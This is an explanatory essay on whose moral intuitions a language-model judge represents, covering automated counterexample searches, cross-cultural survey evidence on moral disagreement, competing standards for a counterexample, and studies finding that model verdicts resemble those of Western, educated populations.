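# Whose Moral Intuitions a Language-Model Judge Represents

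## How a language model comes to stand in for human moral intuitions

Moral philosophers test general principles against particular cases. If a principle implies a verdict that looks plainly mistaken in some case, that is a reason to change the principle. Until recently, people both invented the cases and judged them. Researchers have begun to give both tasks to language models, which are computer systems that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. A language model acts as a judge when its verdict on a moral case replaces people's verdicts. Its usefulness depends on how well its verdicts match those of the people it replaces, and so on who those people are.

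### The method of counterexample

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates turns a remark by Cephalus into a definition of justice as telling the truth and paying back what one has received. He then supposes that someone borrows weapons from a sane friend who later goes mad and asks for them back. Socrates says that returning them would not be just, "as everyone I presume would admit". Cephalus agrees, and Socrates concludes that the definition fails.

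The argument has a simple form.

1. The principle implies a certain verdict on the case. (Returning the weapons is just.)
2. That verdict is mistaken. (Returning the weapons is not just.)
3. So the principle is false as it stands, and its defender must revise it or give it up.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of the principle has to deny one of them. Anyone can check the premise that the principle implies the verdict by reading the principle and the case side by side. The premise that the verdict is mistaken is harder to check. Socrates rests it on what everyone would admit, though of the people present only Cephalus voices his agreement. A counterexample is thus a case in which a principle implies a moral verdict that people reject, and whoever uses one has to state whether "people" means everyone, three quarters of the adults in a country, or a panel of philosophers.

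Cephalus gives up his definition and leaves for a sacrifice. Polemarchus takes over the argument and holds that justice means doing good to friends and harm to enemies. Socrates points out that people misjudge one another, so a man who followed this rule could harm the good and help the bad. Polemarchus revises his definition instead of giving it up, saying that a friend is someone who both seems good and is good. Socrates then attacks the revised version as well.

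A philosopher can also keep the principle and drop the judgment. In reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls made standard in moral philosophy, one adjusts principles and judgments until they fit each other. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) gives an example from Rawls of a principle that has to give way. The idea that the will of the majority is inherently just may seem plausible, but it conflicts with the firm judgment that each person has an inviolable right to freedom of conscience. Where the principle has strong support and the judgment does not, the judgment may have to give way instead, so a counterexample is only as strong as the judgment behind it.

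### The automated search

A program can run the exchange between Socrates and Polemarchus without either of them. The steps are these.

1. A person supplies a principle in ordinary words.
2. A language model acting as generator writes candidate cases, situations that might be counterexamples to the principle.
3. The judge, which may be the same model or a different one, reads each candidate case and gives a verdict on it.
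4. The program compares the judge's verdict with the verdict that the principle implies. Where they conflict, it records a counterexample, and it picks the case with the clearest conflict as the winner.
5. A model rewrites the principle so that it agrees with the judge about the winning case.
6. The revised principle goes back to the generator, and the loop repeats until no new case succeeds or the budget runs out.

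Several published systems contain most of these parts. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) ran such a loop on definitions of twenty concepts, such as "friend" and "to lie", rather than on moral principles. Against the definition "A game is an activity done for fun", a model offered a stressed professional poker player who takes no pleasure in the game. Another model instance then revised the definition, under instructions not to switch to a different concept or merely list exceptions. Drucker and Mahowald ran 7,200 such cycles. A revision followed every proposed case, and a model judge rated the cases separately, accepting more of them than human raters did.

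Work on robots applies a similar procedure to rules of conduct. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used models to write rules for robots and then amend them automatically. For one set of generated rules, the amendments raised agreement with the desired answers on the team's own benchmark from 68.7% to 80.6%. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) uses a single model as generator, judge and repairer. It prompts the model to find ethical problems with a rule and propose a modified rule that addresses them, taking into account every problem found in earlier rounds.

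Researchers can also use a model's judgments to filter a dataset. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) built a set of 1,290 requests for help, most of which involve breaking rules that do not deserve obedience. A model wrote the requests, and a model screened them by answering whether a reasonable person would immediately agree that the rule was unjust. It rejected cases in which such a person could plausibly defend the rule. People also reviewed the dataset, but at the screening step the model judged what a reasonable person would think.

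Researchers replace people with a model at this step mostly because of the number of judgments needed. Drucker and Mahowald had a model judge 3,000 counterexamples, while their five human raters covered 60. The robot dataset holds about 2.9 million actions and instructions, and people labelled 1,140 of them. Having fifty people judge each case in a search of 7,200 cycles would require 360,000 verdicts. They would also have to judge the cases in sequence, because each new case challenges the latest version of the principle, which the program cannot write until it has the verdict on the previous case. If each survey took a day, a fifty-round search would take fifty days. Long surveys also risk losing people's attention, as Dillion, Tandon and colleagues pointed out in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), whereas a model can rapidly answer hundreds of questions.

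### A harmless act and a divided public

Western philosophers have argued since John Stuart Mill about whether an act that harms no one can be wrong. One school of psychologists held that moral issues in all cultures are ultimately about harm, rights or justice. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, wrote a set of stories to test that view. In one, a car kills a family's dog in front of their house. They have heard that dog meat is delicious, so they cut up the body, cook it and eat it for dinner.

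The family did not kill the dog, and the researchers wrote the story to contain no harmful intention or consequence. The principle therefore implies that the family does nothing wrong. This depends on the reader accepting that the act is harmless, so the researchers asked everyone they interviewed whether anyone was hurt. Among the adults, 23% thought the family might harm itself, mostly by falling ill, and 10% named some other possible victim. The principle does not apply to the case for a reader who sees a victim, so that reader's verdict of "wrong" does not count against it.

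Suppose a search produces this story as a candidate case. If the judge outputs "wrong", the program records a counterexample and rewrites the principle, perhaps as "an act that harms no one and shows no disrespect for the dead is not wrong". If it outputs "not wrong", the program keeps the principle and the generator produces another case. The result depends only on the judge's answer, even though people from different places and social classes disagree about the story.

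The reference population is the people whose verdicts the judge has to predict, such as all adults in Brazil. The verdict share is the fraction of that population that gives a particular verdict on a case. The modal verdict is the most common verdict, whatever its share. A split case is one in which no verdict reaches the share required for a counterexample.

Suppose a researcher asks 100 people about two cases and counts a case as a counterexample only if at least 75 reject the principle's verdict. In the first case, 90 people answer "wrong" and 10 answer "not wrong". In the second, the numbers are 52 and 48. The modal verdict is "wrong" in both cases, but only the first is a counterexample, and the second is split. A judge that predicted the modal verdict perfectly would answer "wrong" both times, and the program would repair the principle twice. The threshold of 75 is a choice, and a researcher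 could defend a lower one, but if a bare majority were enough, four people changing their minds could overturn the second counterexample.

Real datasets lose the same information. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) collected US residents' verdicts on whether someone may break a familiar rule in unusual circumstances. Only 4.65% would let a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours skip to the front of a line, and 31.67% would let a small child jump into a pool with a big splash when the rule exists to protect artworks from the water. Both cases are labelled "stick to the rule". In contrast, 88.37% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order without waiting, and 70.27% would let a child jump into the pool to escape a bee. Both of these are labelled "break the rule". By a three-quarters standard, respondents were split on both pool cases, but the labels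 do not show this.

### Why researchers came to trust such judges

Delphi brought wide attention to the idea of predicting moral verdicts by machine. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained the system on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. Delphi answered that killing a bear is wrong, killing one to save a child is okay, and killing one to please a child is wrong. It gave the correct judgment on 92.8% of examples it had not seen, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model of the period. Its public demonstration received more than four million queries.

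The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), states that these judgments came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. It also links Delphi to a procedure that Rawls proposed in 1951, in which a philosopher presents many situations to many people and looks for patterns in their answers. Rawls later added principles of justice as a check on popular judgment, since widely held beliefs can be prejudices. Delphi carried out only the part that gathers and predicts opinion.

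*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the preprint, objected to the step from predicting opinion to issuing verdicts. It argued that even a diverse and representative sample of moral judgments would be useful only for descriptive ethics, the study of what people think is right, whereas a moral judgment prescribes how things ought to be. The objection applies to the search loop because the judge at best predicts that people would call an act wrong, and the program then treats the principle as refuted. That step needs a justification. Socrates relied on universal agreement, and a weaker standard needs its own defence.

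Researchers nonetheless kept scoring models against single reference answers. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' labels. Ten examined whether a verdict fell within the range that reasonable people could hold.

In 2023 Dillion and colleagues showed GPT-3.5, a general model from OpenAI, 16 short scenarios as examples and then had it rate 464 others from five published papers. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the average human ratings. The model also outperformed Delphi, the specialised model. Within one of the datasets, the correlation stayed above 0.93 for men and women and for different age groups. Dillion and colleagues called the finding "just one anecdote" and added that a model of this kind can act as only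 a single participant.

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) replicated this result in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, using 727 Americans and 144 scenarios, half of them newly written so that they were unlikely to be in the models' training data. They describe the earlier human data as coming from US samples. Correlations with the average ratings ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. This is strong evidence that language models can predict how the average American rates an ordinary moral scenario.

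### What a correlation of averages leaves open

For each scenario *i*, write *m*ᵢ for the model's rating and *h*ᵢ for the average of the human ratings, with *m̄* and *h̄* for the means of these numbers over all scenarios. The correlation is

*r* = Σ(*m*ᵢ − *m̄*)(*h*ᵢ − *h̄*) / √[Σ(*m*ᵢ − *m̄*)² · Σ(*h*ᵢ − *h̄*)²].

The correlation coefficient equals 1 when the model's ratings rise and fall in exact proportion to the human averages, and 0 when the two have no linear relation.

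A high correlation between a model's moral ratings and people's is easier to reach when the scenarios differ widely in how moral they are. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) notes that the immoral acts in the 2023 set ranged from yelling at a server to harming another person, and that the set also included good deeds, such as saving someone from an oncoming car. A model that can tell kindness from cruelty will do well on such a list. A search for counterexamples focuses on doubtful cases, and GPT-3.5 did worse on those even in 2023. It didn't rate coaches rooting for the opposing team as wrong, though people did, and it rated killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

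A constant difference between the two sets of ratings also has no effect on *r*. If a model rated every act one point more harshly than people do, *r* would not change, but acts that people find just acceptable would be rated as wrong. GPT-3.5 showed a small shift of this kind in the 2026 study. Its ratings of the older scenarios correlated with the human averages at 0.97 or above but were harsher overall by between 0.10 and 0.66 points on a scale from −4 to +4.

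A high *r* also doesn't show whose average the model predicts. A second population could agree with Americans on 454 of the 464 scenarios and differ by two points on the other ten, which concern food, sex and the treatment of the dead. The two populations' averages would still correlate almost perfectly, so a model could correlate at about 0.95 with both, whichever one it matched on the ten scenarios that matter for a principle about harmless acts.

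Disagreement within a population is lost even earlier, when the researcher averages the ratings to compute *h*ᵢ. The story of the family that eats its dog could average −1 because everyone finds the meal slightly wrong and rates it −1, or because half the people rate it −2 and the other half rate it 0, meaning morally neutral. The correlation is the same either way, but the story is a counterexample if people agree and a split case if they are divided.

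## How far people disagree about moral cases, and what disagreement does to a counterexample

Groups of people, even within one city, disagree sharply about whether it is wrong for a family to eat its dog. Studies of moral judgments about sacrifice, accident and intention have found similar differences, and also patterns that hold in every country studied. A language-model judge would have to reproduce both. Whether a divided verdict can refute a principle depends on the standard that a counterexample has to meet.

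### The dog story in three cities

Haidt and colleagues interviewed 180 adults in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Recife in the poor north-east and Porto Alegre in the wealthy south. In each city, half the adults were university students of high social status. The other half had low status and included night-school pupils in Recife, maids and gardeners in Porto Alegre, and people the interviewers approached outside a McDonald's in West Philadelphia.

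The interviewer asked two questions to find out whether a person treated the meal as a moral violation. The first was whether the family should be stopped or punished in any way. For the second, the interviewer described two foreign countries, one where people often do this and one where they never do, and asked whether both customs were OK. Someone who called one of the customs bad was treating the act as wrong everywhere rather than as a local convention. Each group in the table had 30 people.

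| Group | Would stop or punish the family | Treat the act as wrong everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Recife, low status | 57% | 60% |
| Recife, high status | 40% | 13% |
| Porto Alegre, low status | 50% | 60% |
| Porto Alegre, high status | 33% | 17% |
| Philadelphia, low status | 80% | 57% |
| Philadelphia, high status | 10% | 7% |

If a counterexample to the principle that an act that harms no one is not wrong must lead three quarters of a group to reject the principle's verdict, whether the story qualifies depends on what counts as rejection. If wanting to stop or punish the family counts, the story is a counterexample for the low-status Philadelphians. It is not one for the Philadelphia students, 90% of whom would leave the family alone, or for the four Brazilian groups, which are all split. If rejection means treating the act as wrong everywhere, the story is not a counterexample for any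 group, because the students in all three cities accept both customs by large majorities and the low-status groups are split. The 80% figure for the low-status Philadelphians is also uncertain, since it represents 24 people out of 30. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%, so the true share could be above or below three quarters.

The interviewers also asked simply whether each act was wrong, but the published figures are averages over five stories, which also include a woman who cleans her bathroom with an old national flag and a son who breaks a deathbed promise to visit his mother's grave. The Philadelphia students called 40% of these acts at least a little wrong but wanted interference in only 19%. A judge's one-word verdict of "wrong" could therefore match the views of quite different shares of people, depending on which question it is taken to answer.

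The share of a whole city that would want to stop or punish the family depends on who lives there. If a fraction *w* of Philadelphians answered like the low-status group and the rest like the students, that share would be 0.80*w* + 0.10(1 − *w*). It reaches 75% only if *w* is at least 0.93. With equal numbers of each, it is 45%, which is far from the share in either group.

Social class mostly made more difference than the city did. Philadelphia students had more in common with Brazilian students than with their poorer neighbours, so a researcher who interviewed only students in the three cities would have overestimated how far people agree. The groups also seemed to disagree about what morality covers. In the groups that mostly tolerated the acts, people's verdicts on the two customs matched their answers about whether anyone was hurt 66% of the time, and their answers about whether the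 act would bother them 55% of the time. In the groups that mostly condemned the acts, the figures were 56% and 70%. Many people in the condemning groups thought an act could be wrong without a victim, which the principle denies.

### Sacrificing one person to save several

Larger surveys cover many more countries but ask less about each case. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. A program varied nine features of the accidents, including the number of people, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing the road legally. Researchers later gave language models similar choices.

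For each feature, Awad and colleagues estimated how much it changed a character's chance of survival, averaging over the other features. For age the estimate is

Δ = P(spared | young) − P(spared | old) = 0.49.

In a choice between a young group and an old one, the two probabilities add up to 1, so a difference of 0.49 means about 75% of decisions spared the young. The other strong preferences were for people over animals and more lives over fewer. Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about themselves. Their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion changed the strength of the preferences slightly and never reversed one.

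Countries differed more. The researchers grouped 130 of them by their preferences and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern one, which is largely Latin American.

A second mode of the same website offered three versions of the trolley problem, a standard philosophical case about killing one person to save five. In Switch, a man can divert a runaway railway car onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Loop is similar, except that the side track leads back to the five, and only the body of the one person stops the car. In Footbridge, the man has to push a large person off a bridge into the car's path. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020)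 analysed answers from 70,000 people, with at least 200 from each country. On average across countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and the order was the same in all 42 countries.

Philosophers often use Footbridge as a counterexample to the principle that one should always save the greatest number. In these data, respondents split close to evenly on whether the sacrifice is acceptable. The share who accept it also seems to change over time. Awad and colleagues cite other research in which acceptance of such sacrifices rose over several decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990.

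A shared order of cases does not settle whether any of them is a counterexample. Write *s*(*c*, *i*) for the share of people in country *c* who accept the sacrifice in case *i*. The common pattern is

*s*(*c*, Switch) > *s*(*c*, Loop) > *s*(*c*, Footbridge) for every country *c*.

By a three-quarters standard, Footbridge refutes the principle only where 1 − *s*(*c*, Footbridge) is at least 0.75. One country could have shares of 85%, 75% and 60% for three cases, and another 60%, 45% and 20%, with Footbridge last in both. The order is the same, but 1 − *s*(*c*, Footbridge) is 0.40 in the first country, which makes Footbridge a split case, and 0.80 in the second, which makes it a counterexample. A judge that had learned only the order could not tell which of the two Footbridge was in a given country.

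Acceptance levels varied between countries, most of all for Footbridge. People in China and Japan accepted sacrifice less often than people in the United States, though other Asian countries were closer to the American figures. Dividing societies into Western and non-Western would not predict the answers well, since *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of such sacrifices in a farming population in Nicaragua.

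The website's visitors chose to take part, and 36% of those who described themselves were young, college-educated men. The interviews in Brazil and Philadelphia suggest that this skew matters. If educated people in different countries resemble one another more than they resemble their poorer neighbours, a survey of educated people in 42 countries will understate how much people around the world disagree.

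### Accidents and intentions

Most people in industrialised societies accept that harming someone by accident is less wrong than causing the same harm on purpose. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested whether 322 people in ten societies agreed. Eight of the societies were small communities of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, and the others were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural Western community. The researchers told them stories about hitting someone, poisoning a village well, taking another person's bag and breaking a food taboo. Some people heard that the act was deliberate or that the person had a motive for it, and others that it was an accident or that the person had a reason to avoid it.

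Across all societies, intention or motive multiplied the odds of a harsher judgment by about five. If 40% of people rated an accident as bad or worse, for example, a fivefold increase in the odds would raise that share to 77% for the deliberate act. The factor was 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning the well, but only 1.5 for the food taboo.

The effect was largest in the two Western communities. It was not statistically significant overall among the Himba, herders in southern Africa, or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. With about 30 people per society, the study could have missed a small effect. Still, another experiment supports the Yasawa result. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* describes work by McNamara and colleagues in which indigenous Fijians on the island judged accidental harms more harshly than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did. Prompting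 people to think about a character's thoughts also influenced the islanders more than the other groups. Perhaps the islanders do not usually consider those thoughts when they judge an act, because some Pacific societies discourage speculation about other people's reasons.

In virtually every society, people judged a blow much less severely if the person struck in self-defence or to reach a bucket needed to put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes greatly reduced blame in Los Angeles but did not reduce it on Yasawa. No society excused a man for hitting someone weak because he sincerely believed it was good for the victim. As in the trolley cases, Barrett and colleagues found that societies shared some basic judgments but differed widely in how much each consideration counted.

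### Whether intuitions are stable across groups

Experimental philosophers, who study philosophical intuitions through surveys and experiments, have argued for two decades about how much these intuitions differ between groups. Knobe's *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* cited 30 studies with 12,696 participants and called the lack of demographic influence shocking. Stich and Machery's reply, *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (2021), accused Knobe of cherry-picking the evidence and included a long table of studies reporting differences. The commentator Downes noted that the pair eventually counted 90 such studies with more than 75,000 participants. Knobe objected that many of these studies concern personality or thinking style rather than culture, age or gender.

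Knobe, in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, also argued that studies that find statistically significant differences can still show great robustness. Suppose 60% of 2,000 people in one country give a verdict and 55% of 2,000 people in another do. The difference is statistically significant, yet both countries lean the same way by similar amounts. The two sides could agree about these numbers and still disagree about whether the difference or the similarity matters. A difference matters most for a counterexample when it carries a verdict across the threshold. A gap of five points seldom does this, but the gap of 70 points between the two groups in Philadelphia does.

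Intuitions can also be stable across groups even when people within each group disagree deeply. Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, reanalysed a large cross-cultural survey about whether people could have free will if earlier events determined everything they did. Overall, 47% answered that they could and 53% that they could not, so about half the participants were wrong, whichever answer is right.

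Two different situations could produce such figures. One culture might answer "yes" almost unanimously and another "no", in which case a judge trained mostly on text from one culture would be wrong about other cultures. Or people everywhere might feel drawn to both answers and divide about evenly. The source of the text would then matter little, but any single answer would still misrepresent about half of every population. The dog story resembles the first situation, with social classes in place of cultures. Footbridge resembles both, because the share varies between countries and averages near 50%.

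### Telling disagreement from misunderstanding

Two people who give opposite verdicts may have different cases in mind. Richard Shweder and colleagues found that people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar condemned widows who ate fish, while Americans saw the prohibition as only a local custom. Elliot Turiel and colleagues objected that the story meant different things in the two places. People in Bhubaneswar believe that fish arouses sexual desire, and that a widow who eats it will act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans might agree that wronging a husband is bad but not believe that eating fish has this effect. The two groups would then have a factual dispute about the effects of eating fish, which would not refute a principle about harmless acts.

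Haidt and colleagues designed their interviews with this objection in mind. They asked whether anyone was hurt and found no significant difference between the adult groups in how much harm they saw. They then repeated the analysis using only answers from people who saw no victim and would be bothered by the act. Across the five stories, the share of low-status Philadelphians who wanted interference rose from 63% to 78%, and the share of students fell from 19% to 16%. The gap widened under this restriction, so different beliefs about harm cannot explain it.

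Filtering out everyone who names a victim also removes some people who really do reject the principle, because people who find an act wrong sometimes look for a victim afterwards. One child, for example, condemned the woman who cleaned with the flag because the flag might clog the drain.

Translation can create false differences too. To check for this, professional translators translated the interview script from English into Portuguese and back, and separate readers compared the versions. For the Moral Machine, Awad and colleagues checked that the same three clusters of countries appeared among visitors who had used only the pictures. Barrett and colleagues asked listeners whether each act was intentional and how it affected the victim, since someone who thought a man had tripped on purpose would not be judging an accident.

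To check that the children were paying attention, the interviewers in Brazil and Philadelphia told each one about a girl who goes for a walk dressed entirely in blue. They replaced the eight children who did not call this perfectly OK. Some children seemed to condemn everything to appear good, so the interviewers first explained that countries may differ over food, but slavery is a bad custom anywhere.

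Asking the same question twice is another check, because careless answers should change. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, took 135 personal disputes from an internet forum where users decide who was at fault. They chose many that had divided the forum. Among participants who were told nothing about other people's views, only 5.3% of judgments changed or became less confident the second time. Someone guessing at random would change sides half the time. The second question came soon after the first, though, so memory or a wish to be consistent may explain part of this stability. Separately, in the forum's own comments, when verdicts were almost evenly divided, commenters on the smaller side were sometimes the more certain, which would be odd if their answers came from confusion.

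None of these checks help when a short description leaves too much open. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, asked people about a farmer who shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. The answers were 59% support, 24% neutral and 18% blame, which would fit ten, four and three people out of 17. The description does not say that the stranger had a weapon, yet the researchers' software, which uses a language model to extract features, listed an armed attacker. If readers also assumed different details, some were judging self-defence and others the killing of a lost traveller. A case like this needs rewriting before anyone treats the split in answers as moral disagreement.

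### Three standards for a counterexample

Some disagreement remains after these checks, and how it affects a principle depends on the standard for counterexamples. One possible standard is the inquirer's own considered judgment. A case then refutes a principle for a person who, after reflection, still finds the principle's verdict on that case mistaken. Reflective equilibrium usually works this way.

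A case that divides people can still be a good counterexample by this standard. A Philadelphian who is sure that the family did wrong should give up the principle about harmless acts, and a student who sees nothing wrong may keep it. If there is a single right answer, one of them is mistaken, but counting how many people agree with each won't show which. The count may still give them a reason for doubt. In the study by Chen and colleagues, telling participants how the forum had divided raised the proportion of changed or less confident judgments from 5.3% to 15.9%. Philosophers disagree about whether people ought to become less confident. Someone with good reason to think the others misread the case can reasonably keep their judgment.

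A second standard is near-universal agreement, the kind Socrates appealed to, with a threshold such as three quarters of a reference population. A case that splits people fails this standard by definition. The threshold can also apply to each group separately, so that a large group cannot outvote a small one. The dog story would refute nothing by this standard, but the self-defence story might well refute the principle that it is always seriously wrong to hit someone, even if every group had to meet the threshold. Barrett and colleagues reported average ratings, though, not the shares of people that the threshold requires.

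One argument supports a much lower threshold. Suppose that 100 people judge a case independently and that each has a 60% chance of being right. By the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about voting, a split of 52 to 48 favours the majority by a factor of (0.6/0.4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. Even a bare majority would then be useful evidence. But people who grew up in the same place and class did not form their views independently, and a shared bias could make most of them more likely to be wrong than right. Sixty interviews in Philadelphia may be closer to two independent opinions than to sixty. Agreement between people with very different upbringings is stronger evidence because no single upbringing explains it.

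Even universal agreement can be mistaken. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes three intuitions about moral luck: someone whose behaviour leads to no bad outcome deserves little blame, someone who behaves in exactly the same way but causes a bad outcome deserves a lot, and a difference in outcome alone cannot affect how much blame a person deserves. Each seems right, but they cannot all be true. If everyone shared them, all three would still meet the near-universal standard.

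A third standard is agreement among experts. Its supporters argue that surveys of untrained people matter little, because philosophers have practised judging cases just as mathematicians have practised checking proofs. This argument is called the expertise defence. Training might well help, since philosophers learn to accept the stated facts of a case, notice distinctions such as the one between Switch and Loop, and separate what is wrong from what is merely disgusting. If they agreed that the family did nothing wrong, the story would not be a counterexample by this standard, whatever the public thought.

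Critics reply that a mathematician can discover an error in a proof, while a philosopher seldom gets independent evidence that a moral verdict was wrong. Without such correction, practice may make philosophers more confident without making them more accurate. Philosophers also know which theories a famous case is supposed to support or refute, and students whose verdicts differ from their teachers' may leave the subject. Stich and Machery list a study by Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman, who found that philosophers attribute knowledge differently from all other academics. The study concerns knowledge rather than morality, and the difference alone cannot settle whether philosophers are "expert or esoteric", in the words of its title.

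Philosophers may also share the outlook of the educated class they are recruited from. On the dog story, students were the most tolerant group in each city, so a panel of philosophers might agree for reasons that have little to do with skill. One advantage of training is careful attention to the stated facts, but researchers can get some of that benefit without it by checking how ordinary people understood a case. The defence is strongest where a case is complicated and the public's answers reflect misreading, and weaker where people understand a simple case and still disagree.

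Official bodies can also depart from public opinion on purpose. In 2017 the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving ruled out any distinction by age in unavoidable accidents, although about three quarters of Moral Machine decisions spared the young. The rule does not have to predict what people would choose, but anyone defending it has to give reasons, such as the equal worth of every life, and survey results alone are not enough to refute those reasons.

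### What a split case can still establish

Some would say that a case that divides people still shows that a principle is contested, even though it leaves open whether the principle is true. Someone who argues for a policy from the premise that harmless acts are never wrong must first defend that premise if half the audience rejects what it implies about the dog.

However, the same case also makes the opposite principle contested. Suppose 52 people out of 100 think the family acted wrongly and 48 think it did not. If a program rewrites the principle to forbid disrespect for the dead, the 52 will no longer object, but the 48 will. A split case therefore gives no reason to prefer the revised principle, and a search would do better to record the case as contested and leave the principle unchanged. Many principles worth discussing will have some contested cases, so finding one is a much weaker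 result than finding a counterexample.

The judge's task differs under these standards. If a counterexample needs near-universal agreement, the judge only has to estimate the share of a population that gives the verdict well enough to place it above or below the threshold. If it needs expert agreement, the judge has to predict the experts' verdicts, and one that matched the general public would be wrong whenever the public and the experts diverged. An inquirer who relies on their own considered judgment can read the case and decide. A judge that predicts a population's verdicts then provides at most evidence about what other people think, and the model that generated the case is more useful.

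## Which cultures and social groups a model's moral verdicts resemble

Researchers have put the same survey questions to language models and to people in dozens of countries. The models' answers are usually closest to those of people in rich Western countries. Compared with the average American, the models give more weight to the moral concerns that liberals stress. Researchers disagree about how much these results depend on how they ask the questions.

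### How researchers measure resemblance

Most international comparisons use the World Values Survey, in which interviewers question adults in more than 60 countries about family, religion, politics and morality. Respondents rate how justifiable they find each of 19 actions, such as divorce or accepting a bribe, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The Pew Research Center has also asked people in 39 countries whether certain behaviours are morally acceptable. Researchers put these questions to a model, often many times, and compare its average answers with each country's.

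Write *m*ᵢ for the model's average score on question *i*, *h*ᵢ for a country's average score and *n* for the number of questions. One way to compare them is the distance

*d* = √[Σ(*m*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ)² / *n*],

which is 0 if all the scores are the same. Another is the correlation *r*, calculated over the questions for one country at a time. These invented scores show how the two measures can disagree.

| Action | Model | Country A | Country B |
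|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Abortion | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Casual sex | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Avoiding a bus fare | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Each of Country A's scores differs from the model's by one point, so *d* = 1. Each of Country B's scores is three points lower than the model's, so *d* = 3. But Country B's scores rise and fall exactly as the model's do, so *r* = 1, compared with 0.86 for Country A. The model is therefore closer to Country A by distance and to Country B by correlation.

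Suppose a score above 5.5, the middle of the scale, means "acceptable". The model's verdicts then match Country A's on three of the four actions and Country B's on only two. A researcher who looked only at correlations would use the model as a judge for Country B, the worse match.

### Distance from the United States

Much of this research starts from *Which Humans?*, a September 2023 working paper by Atari, Xue and colleagues. They gave the World Values Survey to one of OpenAI's GPT models, collected 1,000 answers to each question, and compared them with answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations. After cleaning, the data had 262 variables, many of them about trust, politics or religion rather than right and wrong.

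Each nation's resemblance to the model was measured as the correlation between the model's answers and the nation's average answers. Resemblance fell with cultural distance from the United States, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 nations that had an existing measure of this distance. Cultural distance therefore accounts statistically for about half of the variation in resemblance (0.70 squared is 0.49). Resemblance rose with a nation's income per person and its score on the United Nations' index of human development, with a correlation of 0.85 in both cases.

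A separate analysis grouped the model with the United States and Uruguay, and then with a cluster that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were furthest away. Atari and colleagues describe the model's answers as WEIRD, a term psychologists use for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. But the model was an outlier among all the nations, including the Western ones, on two of the 20 main dimensions along which the answers varied.

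Atari later said in an interview that his team had repeated the analysis with newer models and with the questions in Spanish, and that the results hardly changed (MacAndrew, 2026, *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*). The article gives no figures for the repeated analysis.

Other researchers have found the same tilt with different measures. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) compared the full spread of answers from five models with the spread in each country. They ranked the countries by similarity to each model, and again by how Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic they are. They measured how well the rankings agreed on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. For GPT-3.5, agreement was 0.42 with the ranking by democracy and 0.28 with the division into Western and non-Western countries. For BLOOM,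 an open model trained on text in 46 languages, the figures were 0.30 and 0.11.

One of the questions was whether a man can be justified in beating his wife. GPT-3.5 answered "never", as did 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of people in Tajikistan. This answer will satisfy a researcher who wants the judge to be right, but it is a poor prediction of verdicts in Tajikistan. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the diversity of less Western models comes with more answers that conflict with human rights. Their figures support this only weakly. BLOOM conflicted with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 15.6% of its answers and GPT-4 in 11.9%, but GPT-3.5 and the less Western Chinese model Qwen were almost level, at 13.9% and 14.0%.

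### Differences between moral subjects

A model can be close to Western opinion on average but far from it on a particular subject. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for its verdict on 13 actions from the World Values Survey and a similar European study. They asked in the languages interviewers had used in each country. The answers varied with the language but were still closest to public opinion in English-speaking and Western European countries.

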